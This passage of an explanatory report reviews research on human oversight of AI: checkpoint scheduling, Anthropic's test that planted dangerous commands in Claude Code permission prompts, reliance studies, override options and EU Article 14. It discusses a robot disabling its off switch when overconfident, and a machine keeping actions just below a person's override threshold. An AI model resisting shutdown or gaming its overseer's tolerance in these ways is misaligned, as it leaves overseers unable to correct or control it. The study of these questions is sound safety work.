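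Scores depended heavily on the timing of the defence. Sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser favoured sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, even when they kept the same defence. They were much less likely to switch after a good game. Players sometimes changed their defence after a loss, but often not towards the approach that worked. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players took losing as a sign of too little defence and held back their attackers to compensate.

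The study shows which decisions people changed but not whom they blamed, because Parakh and Feigh have not yet analysed the questionnaires about the players' reasons. The "best" defence is only the one that scored best in these games. Nobody played a version with immediate feedback, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem the delay caused. It does show that people can respond to a failure by correcting the wrong thing, which leaves the bad advice in place.

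Checking each step separately can also let through a harmless-looking step that completes a harmful series of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences.

### When a check is worth the effort

A simple rule says that a person should check when

error probability × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

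Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and each harmful action takes 500 minutes to repair. A check that catches 80% of them saves an average of 0.01 · 0.8 · 500 = 4 minutes of repair per action checked. A check that catches only 13.6%, the rate in an experiment described below, saves about 41 seconds. If the check that catches 80% takes two minutes, it is worth doing. A quick glance may also be worth the few seconds it takes, but it lets most of the harm through.

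The rule helps explain why people skim. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the careful check is worth only 24 seconds of the user's time but takes two minutes. Checking 100 prompts a day this way would also take more than three hours. So as an agent becomes more reliable, its user has less reason to check any one action, even though a rare mistake can be as damaging as before.

As with clarifying questions, it also matters whether an action can be reversed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. The checking rule leaves out the time lost to false alarms, when a check rejects a good action. It also requires expressing the loss in minutes, which is difficult for a harm such as a private message sent to the wrong person.

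In a sequence, the loss depends on how long a mistake goes unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues found that people usually deal with an agent's mistakes in four stages. They confirm whether the result looks right, search the history for the first wrong step, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything from there. If the next check comes at step j, the expected time is

t_confirm + Σ P(first error at step m) · (t_inspect + t_correct + t_redo) + time for the rest of the task

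where the sum covers every step since the last check. If each step is right 90% of the time, the chance that the first error comes at the third step is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 8.1%, and a ten-step task has only a 35% chance of finishing without an error. More checks add confirmation time but leave fewer steps to search and redo. A program can find the best places to check by working backwards from the end of the task.

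For example, suppose an agent needs 20 seconds for each of ten steps and makes a mistake at step 2. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. If the person also checks after step 5, the agent redoes four steps, which takes 80 seconds, and then continues to step 6. If the mistake is at step 9 instead, the check after step 5 is too early to catch it and only adds time.

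Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

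The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in this comparison contained a mistake. With the step accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks like these would contain no mistake, and the extra checks would only add time. The schedule also assumes that people always recognise a wrong result when they look at it.

### Approving commands one at a time

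Much of the evidence on whether people recognise dangerous actions comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that, by default, another AI model would check commands instead for most individual and team subscribers. This model blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

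Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because if 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. A better measure of their care is whether they refuse the dangerous commands.

To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not on what. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.) The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

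| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check stopped by itself.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. In the example with a 1% error rate and a loss of 500 minutes, this drop reduces the expected time saved by each human check from 51 seconds to 15. Asking for approval more often may therefore make each approval less useful.

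The design limits what these figures can tell us. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the experiment gives a good estimate of the average but says nothing about differences between people. Perhaps everyone notices one dangerous command in seven, or perhaps one person in seven notices nearly all of them, in which case choosing the right reviewers would help a lot. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than following the same ones as they tired. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. (A later section deals with attention over long use.)

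The testers were also working on someone else's code, so none of their own work was at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People working on their own projects would probably be more careful. But the testers may have been more alert than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reports a previous evaluation in which the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. These results suggest the check was not blocking everything. Modest flaws in the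 design also could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, though the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

People were much better at detecting problems in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions as they came up refused about 60% of the 238 prompts that went beyond the task and approved the rest. Letting people write their own permission rules in advance did not help. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved actions individually.

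Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

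Many people had already stopped approving every command. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some commands automatically. Of the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved actions that users had approved automatically. Without an automated check, actions would therefore often run unchecked.

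### Plans, results and high-stakes work

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans. A plan to rewrite a payment system, for example, contains choices that the user has opinions about, while judging a single command takes technical knowledge of its effects. Approving one plan instead of 50 commands also leaves more time for each decision. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans people caught, because users may have rejected sound plans in favor of another approach, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans to see whether anyone noticed.

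Approving a plan also doesn't protect against mistakes in carrying it out. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used different summaries of an agent's work to judge whether its finished answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the displays, so this comparison is only suggestive. But people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a good plan with one badly executed step would seem reasonable too.

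The third study tested an improved display, based on the list of requirements and assumptions, with 12 new people. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the original display. They were right in 37 of 48 judgements, compared with 35, which is no meaningful improvement. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident than people using the original display (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The new display put a green tick beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks made people too confident. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and overlook mistakes elsewhere.

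The best way to present a result probably depends on the task. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should produce whatever makes their work easiest for the particular user to judge, instead of always showing a list of code changes. For someone who asked for a website, this might be a working preview.

For high-stakes work, Anthropic still recommends that users review changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on) themselves. In its earlier article, it called switching to the automated check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The experiment with testers doesn't settle this, because it measured how people handle a stream of mostly routine prompts, not how well an expert reviews one important change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that researchers have rarely tested whether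 findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions.

Users also know better than any automated check what they have authorised. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't necessarily include permission to overwrite their history. An automated check can prevent a lot of damage, but it has to infer what the user authorised, and it doesn't replace their say over what the agent should do.

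### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A person checking advice can err by accepting wrong advice (*over-reliance*) or rejecting correct advice (*under-reliance*). A study needs to measure both, because a person can avoid under-reliance by accepting all advice, or over-reliance by rejecting all of it.

The simplest way to measure whether people rely too much or too little on a machine's advice is to count how often their final decision is wrong when the machine is wrong, and how often it is wrong when the machine is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, explains that this method counts people as relying too much on the machine even when they would have made the same mistake without it. Newer studies therefore ask for an answer before and after the advice, and look only at the cases where the first answer differed from the advice.

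Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice from a machine, and the advice is wrong in 30. In those 30, the person is right in 18 before seeing the advice, then switches to the wrong answer in 6 of the 18. In the other 70, the person is wrong in 20 before seeing the advice and stays wrong in 8 of the 20.

| Measure | All cases | Only cases of initial disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 18 of 30 = 60% | 6 of 18 = 33% |
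| Under-reliance | 8 of 70 = 11% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

The same behaviour looks mainly like over-reliance by one measure and slightly more like under-reliance than over-reliance by the other. The right-hand column is more useful for judging the effect of the advice. Its two figures correspond to w and 1 − c in the accuracy formula from *Beyond AI advice*.

Self-reported trust cannot replace either measure, because someone can trust a system highly and still reject its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis also warn that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the results may not apply to professionals.

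*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) describes an experiment in which people told good advice from bad so poorly that they were about as likely to change their minds for either. The 108 participants each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They gave up 94 of their 203 right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers (42%) when it was right. Their accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 78% of the time.

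Making people try harder doesn't necessarily help them check advice. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a bone disease in imaginary creatures from simulated X-rays. Some were told that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, and others that it was life-threatening and that they could earn £4.50. The second group spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI but was no more accurate, and it relied more on wrong advice. When the stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to stick to a right answer, but this effect disappeared when the stakes were high. Johnson suggests that people under pressure who can't verify their own judgement may defer to the machine.

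### Explanations

Explanations often make advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers but not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In a study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

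The effort needed to check an answer seems to explain much of why some explanations help and others don't. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A route marked on a maze meets this condition because a person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph defending a medical diagnosis may not, because the reader needs medical knowledge to judge it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in a question-answering task.

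*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) found that the timing of explanations also matters. Members of the public each answered 30 science questions, and doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from descriptions. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

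Srinivasan and Thomason then gave people help only when their trust was very low or very high. These are the results at those moments, in cases where the person had initially disagreed with the AI:

| Help | When trust was | Effect on reliance | Effect on final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the AI's answer | Below 5 | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Rose 10–19% |
| Reasons it might be wrong | Above 8 | Over-reliance fell 10–23% | Rose 8–20% |
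| Ten-second pause before deciding | Above 8 | Over-reliance fell | Rose |
| Message that the AI was thinking | Below 5 | No clear improvement | No improvement |

Showing explanations every time worked less well, and always giving reasons for the AI's answer made doctors less accurate. The selective version also takes less effort, since people read the extra text only at certain moments. But it requires a trust rating after every problem, and estimates of trust based on people's behaviour were not accurate enough to replace the ratings. Participants also learned the correct answer each time, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's performance. In a task like the naval battles, nobody can provide that feedback after each step.

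### Confidence displays

A confidence score takes much less effort to read than an explanation. It can direct people's attention to the advice that most needs checking, if the AI makes more mistakes when its confidence is low. In the diabetes study, each of six groups of 18 people received a different aid. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw the AI's confidence, but not in the group that answered questions the AI asked to make them think. Chen and colleagues believe those questions demanded too much effort.

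With such small groups, this is weak evidence that confidence displays are generally better, and other results are less favourable. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when an AI hedged its answers, people accepted fewer of them without becoming more accurate. The same paper cites work in which showing confidence didn't help because people struggled with the same cases that the AI was unsure about.

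People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score if they find out often enough whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants practised predicting from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was correct. They improved even when the AI was overconfident or when higher confidence meant a greater chance of error. As with trust ratings, this learning depends on feedback, which often comes late in sequential tasks.

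### Requiring a first answer

*Cognitive forcing functions* are measures that interrupt automatic acceptance of a machine's answer, such as asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. According to *AI Watchdog*, these measures reduce over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But the paper also cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk assessments in which three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier work, the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

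It is hard to tell how much answering before seeing the advice helps. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps, in which people usually answered first, because this is how researchers measure reliance. When everyone in an experiment answers first, there is no comparison group that doesn't. But answering first isn't enough on its own. The participants in the diabetes study and the doctors in the study by Srinivasan and Thomason all did so, and many still gave up right answers for wrong advice.

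If people had to give their own answer first at every step of a sequential task, they would do most of the work they wanted help with. One interviewee in Zhou and colleagues' study said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". It makes more sense to ask for a first answer only at the few decisions that are hard to reverse and that the person is able to judge. Before an agent plans a trip, for example, the traveller could write down the dates, the budget and the one sight they don't want to miss. This takes a minute and lets them check the finished plan against a standard they set without the agent.

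## Rejecting, interrupting and overriding

A person who spots a mistake in a machine's work still needs a way to do something about it, and their options shrink with time. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to tell 1,000 customers about a sale, and the agent gets the discount wrong. The shopkeeper could override the agent at four different moments:

| Override | What the shopkeeper needs | If they are too late |
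|---|---|---|
| Ignore the advice (the agent has drafted an email for the shopkeeper to send) | Enough knowledge to spot the error, and another way to do the task | They have sent the email themselves and have to deal with the result |
| Veto the action (the agent asks to send the email) | A request that shows the email, and time to read it | The agent starts sending |
| Interrupt the action (the agent is sending the emails) | A sign that something is wrong, a working stop control, and a safe point to stop at | More customers get the wrong price every second |
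| Reverse the action (the agent has finished) | A record of how things were, and the means to restore it | Customers have already acted on the email |

Ignoring advice is the easiest because it requires no action. A veto takes more attention but can still prevent all of the harm. Interrupting usually limits the harm rather than preventing it. If the agent sends ten emails a second and the shopkeeper needs 15 seconds to notice the mistake and press stop, 150 customers will have the wrong price, compared with 15 at one email a second. Slowing a machine down can therefore improve the person's control as much as a better stop button.

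Stopping can also cause damage. If the shopkeeper interrupts an agent after it has deleted the old customer list but before it has saved the new one, the shop has no list. Sometimes it is safest to let the agent finish its current step.

Reversing an action often undoes less of its effect than it seems to. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automatic pricing that set thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A seller can correct a price in seconds, but the correction doesn't recover goods already sold for a penny. A sent email is even harder to reverse. For steps like these, the veto is the last chance to prevent the whole loss.

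### When a machine gains by waiting for the person

All four overrides work only if the machine lets the person use them. A machine could resist being switched off even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a machine a reason to accept being switched off.

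In their game, a robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. The robot wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure what U is. It has three choices:

1. Act at once, bypassing the person. This is worth U.
2. Propose the action and wait. The person either lets the robot go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

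Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the robot's other choices. The gain over the better of those choices is either the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good (here 6) or the expected harm from the cases where it is bad (here 4), whichever is smaller. The gain is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot learns from the judge's decision whether the action is good, and the same reasoning explains why free information never hurts someone who uses it properly.

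This works only if the person's choice depends on the action's value. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 · 2 = 1, less than the 2 the robot would expect from acting at once. A robot that treats the person's choice as equally random therefore has a reason to disable the switch.

People also make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, they let through only a share 1 − e of the good actions and let through a share e of the bad ones, so waiting is worth

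0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

If the person is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is worth 3, which is still more than acting. At 40%, waiting is worth 2, no more than acting. The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted without asking. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only for a person who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

### Why a confident machine stops listening

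The same sum looks quite different for a robot that is surer of itself:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for someone wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 6.9 |

This is sometimes the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

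The robot may be overconfident. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is good when the true probability is 60%. It would bypass even a person who is right 98% of the time, because it estimates that waiting is worth 9.7 and acting 9.8. In reality, waiting would be worth 5.8 and acting 2. People need an off switch most when a robot is confidently wrong, but it then has almost no incentive to respect the switch. The proof therefore gives people little protection unless the robot assigns a substantial probability to being wrong.

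Making the robot less sure of everything isn't a complete solution either. Asking carries no penalty in the game, but with a penalty of 1 per question, waiting for a person who is wrong 30% of the time would be worth no more than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let a fallible person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

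Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model people's mistakes in a generous way. Their fallible person allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. Errors become rare as the stakes rise. Someone who is wrong 30% of the time about an action worth ±10 would be wrong only about 3% of the time about one worth ±40. Real people don't reliably improve like this, and those in Johnson's X-ray experiment didn't.

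Other assumptions matter more in long tasks. The game assumes that the person knows what an action is worth, which is hard to know when the consequences come ten steps later. It also assumes that being switched off is always worth 0, though stopping halfway can be worse than never starting. Finally, the game has only one round. Over many rounds, the robot learns from the person's decisions and becomes more certain of what they want, so it has less reason to wait for them. That is fine if it has learned the right thing. But many people would want to keep the switch even then, and the game values their decisions only for the information they provide, so a robot that thinks it has nothing left to learn has no reason to keep asking.

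### When overriding costs the person something

The off-switch game also leaves out the effort of intervening. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies "intervention games", in which a person can replace any of the machine's actions but incurs a penalty each time. The person and the machine want the same thing, but the person has mistaken beliefs about how the world works. The machine has correct beliefs, knows the person's mistakes, and commits to a way of acting that accounts for the person's likely response.

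One of the simulations is about a car on a motorway where the human driver overestimates the risk of accidents in the faster lanes. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which taking over costs 2:

| Lane the machine picks | True value | Value as the driver sees it | What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | Takes over and moves to the slow lane | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 6 | Leaves the machine alone | 8 |
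| Slow | 5 | 7 | Leaves the machine alone | 5 |

The fast lane is best in theory, but the driver would take over if the machine chose it. To the driver, the slow lane seems worth 7 and the fast lane only 2, so switching is worthwhile even after subtracting the penalty of 2 for taking over. The machine's best choice is the middle lane, which the driver doesn't dislike enough to override. A machine that wrongly assumes the driver agrees with it picks the fast lane and gets 3, less than the 5 the driver would get by driving alone. Similarly, in the simulations, when overriding carried a small penalty, a machine that ignored the driver's mistaken beliefs did worse than one that adopted them. Machines that planned around those beliefs did considerably better than both.

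In the example, raising the penalty for taking over from 2 to 6 would help the driver, who would then put up with the fast lane and get 10. In the simulations, results also moved closer to the best possible as the penalty for overriding rose. Both results follow from assuming that the machine is right about the world. If the driver were right about the accidents instead, the same penalty would keep them in a dangerous lane. A designer who makes overriding slower or more annoying is betting on the machine's judgement, and should do so deliberately.

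Choosing the middle lane can be a decent compromise between two views of the risk. But a machine that can predict how much a person will tolerate before intervening can also keep each action just below that limit, so that the person disagrees with every step but never finds one worth contesting.

### Do overrides improve results?

The best-known field evidence comes from the merchants mentioned earlier, who worked for a car parts retailer and overrode a decision tool 71.24% of the time, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. The tool flagged products to remove from particular stores. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores and let the merchants decide in the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability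 by 5.77%.

An override rate this high would be hard to justify even with a fairly poor tool. If the tool is wrong about 20 products in every 100 and people override it on 71, at most 20 of those overrides can correct an error, and the rest replace a good decision with a bad one.

Products in their growth stage were a clear exception to the average. The merchants increased profits on these products but reduced them on mature and declining ones. In most of the study's robustness checks, an override gained two to four times as much on a growing product as it lost on a mature or declining one, but growing products seem to have been a small minority. The retailer would probably have done better by letting merchants override the tool only for new products than by applying one policy to everything.

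Experiments on people working with AI have also had mixed results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. It also fell short on decision-making tasks, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

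The meta-analysis covers many ways of combining people and AI, so it is only indirect evidence about overrides. Its experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, and AI has improved enormously since then. AI therefore outperforms people on more tasks now, and those are the tasks where combining the two tended to make results worse. The used-car price study described earlier fits this pattern, while the wildfire game is a modest exception.

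### What the person knows and the machine doesn't

An override can improve a decision if the person has relevant information that the machine lacks and can tell when it matters. This is probably the case for growing products, because the tool has little sales history for them and a merchant who talks to customers may know more. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe another example from Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order but didn't take account of which items fold or squash. Workers could see this and fitted some orders into smaller boxes than recommended. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a study of inventory management which concluded that giving store managers discretion may raise profits, because the managers know more.

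But people who are allowed to deviate so that they can use private information can also deviate for other reasons. Some of the Alibaba workers chose larger boxes, perhaps because these were easier to pack. Doctors in another study reordered their work to group similar tasks, which saved them the effort of switching but may have lowered their productivity in the long run. An observer can easily mistake a deviation that saves effort for one based on better information.

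Experience does not always teach people when to stop overriding a machine. If a doctor rejects a machine's recommendation to do a biopsy, they may never find out whether the machine was right, because only the biopsy would have shown it. In theoretical work summarised by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show that even a rational person who learns only from the cases where they act can keep overruling a good machine indefinitely.

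One way to reduce overrides is to build what the person knows into the recommendation. The researchers at Alibaba predicted which orders workers would probably repack and changed the recommended boxes for those orders. Workers could still pick another box, but deviations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. This seems better than making overrides harder, because it reduces the disagreement that leads people to override.

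### Override as a safeguard and as a right

Even where overrides lower the average result, they may still protect against rare disasters. Suppose letting staff override a pricing program loses a company £1,000 a week, but also lets them prevent a £1 million error that happens about once in ten years. The protection is worth about £1,900 a week, so the company should keep the overrides. A six-month experiment would have only a 5% chance of including such an error, so it would most likely show that overrides lose money.

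The argument depends on people catching the error. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the protection is worth about £260 a week and costs more than it saves. However, people are a better safeguard against absurd results than against subtle ones such as a dangerous line of code. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention pricing algorithms that put a textbook on sale for $23 million, which no bookseller would have let through.

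The case for override as a right doesn't depend on results. Someone planning a day trip may drop the aquarium and have a worse afternoon, but the choice is still theirs. A person who wants a marshmallow can reasonably refuse a strawberry from a feeding robot, even if the robot is right about nutrition. In both cases the machine is working towards the person's own ends, so nobody else has the standing to tell them that the override was a mistake.

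This argument is much weaker when other people bear the consequences. The merchants were spending their employer's money, and a driver who overrides a car's brakes puts passengers and pedestrians at risk. An employer can fairly ask for evidence that discretion is worthwhile, and limit it if it isn't. But the employer should then stop holding the merchants responsible for the tool's decisions, for the same reason that Abbink objects to holding drivers responsible when automation fails.

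### How people interrupt AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how users of Claude Code divide their control between approving and interrupting. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

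Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. In its view, beginners have little need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the change, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

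A rate per turn is also hard to interpret without the length of the turns. If experienced users give the agent tasks that take twice as long, interrupting 9% of their turns results in about as many interruptions per hour as beginners interrupting 5% of theirs. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

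The reasons people interrupt an agent are better evidence of whether they are supervising it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% they had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed their request. So people were correcting the agent's work in perhaps a third of interruptions, while some of the others were closer to directing the task than to catching errors. These figures don't measure how many mistakes people missed.

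Fewer interruptions can also be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction.

The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. In the off-switch game, a machine that is unsure what a person wants should behave roughly this way, but Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

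Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It judged that 73% of these actions had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of task, which would make it easier to ask people whether to veto an action only when it might be irreversible.

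These figures come from one company, whose AI model also did the classifying. The comparison by experience doesn't show that individual users changed, because people who trust the agent may be the ones who keep using it. The figures also date from when Claude Code users had to turn off approval prompts themselves. Now that Anthropic has made an automated check the default on most plans, running without manual approval is weaker evidence of a user's trust.

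### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these overrides a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that people assigned to oversee such a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do two things that concern overriding:

- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or otherwise disregard, override or reverse its output
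- intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The safe-state requirement rules out a stop button that leaves the system halfway through something dangerous, a problem the off-switch game doesn't address. A stop button alone doesn't satisfy Article 14, which also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

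Together these cover ignoring, interrupting and reversing, three of the four moments. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum uses where the law considers it disproportionate.

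Article 14 gives the power to override a system to whoever the organisation using it assigns to oversee it. A recruiter must be able to overrule a program that rejects an applicant, but the article doesn't give the applicant that power. Most of the assistants described so far, such as day-trip planners and coding agents, would generally not count as high-risk.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. *Article 113* sets these dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

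Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. Companies that follow such standards can presume they comply with the law. Until the rest appear, a company designing a stop button has to work out for itself what counts as a safe state.

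## Keeping the attention and skill needed to take over

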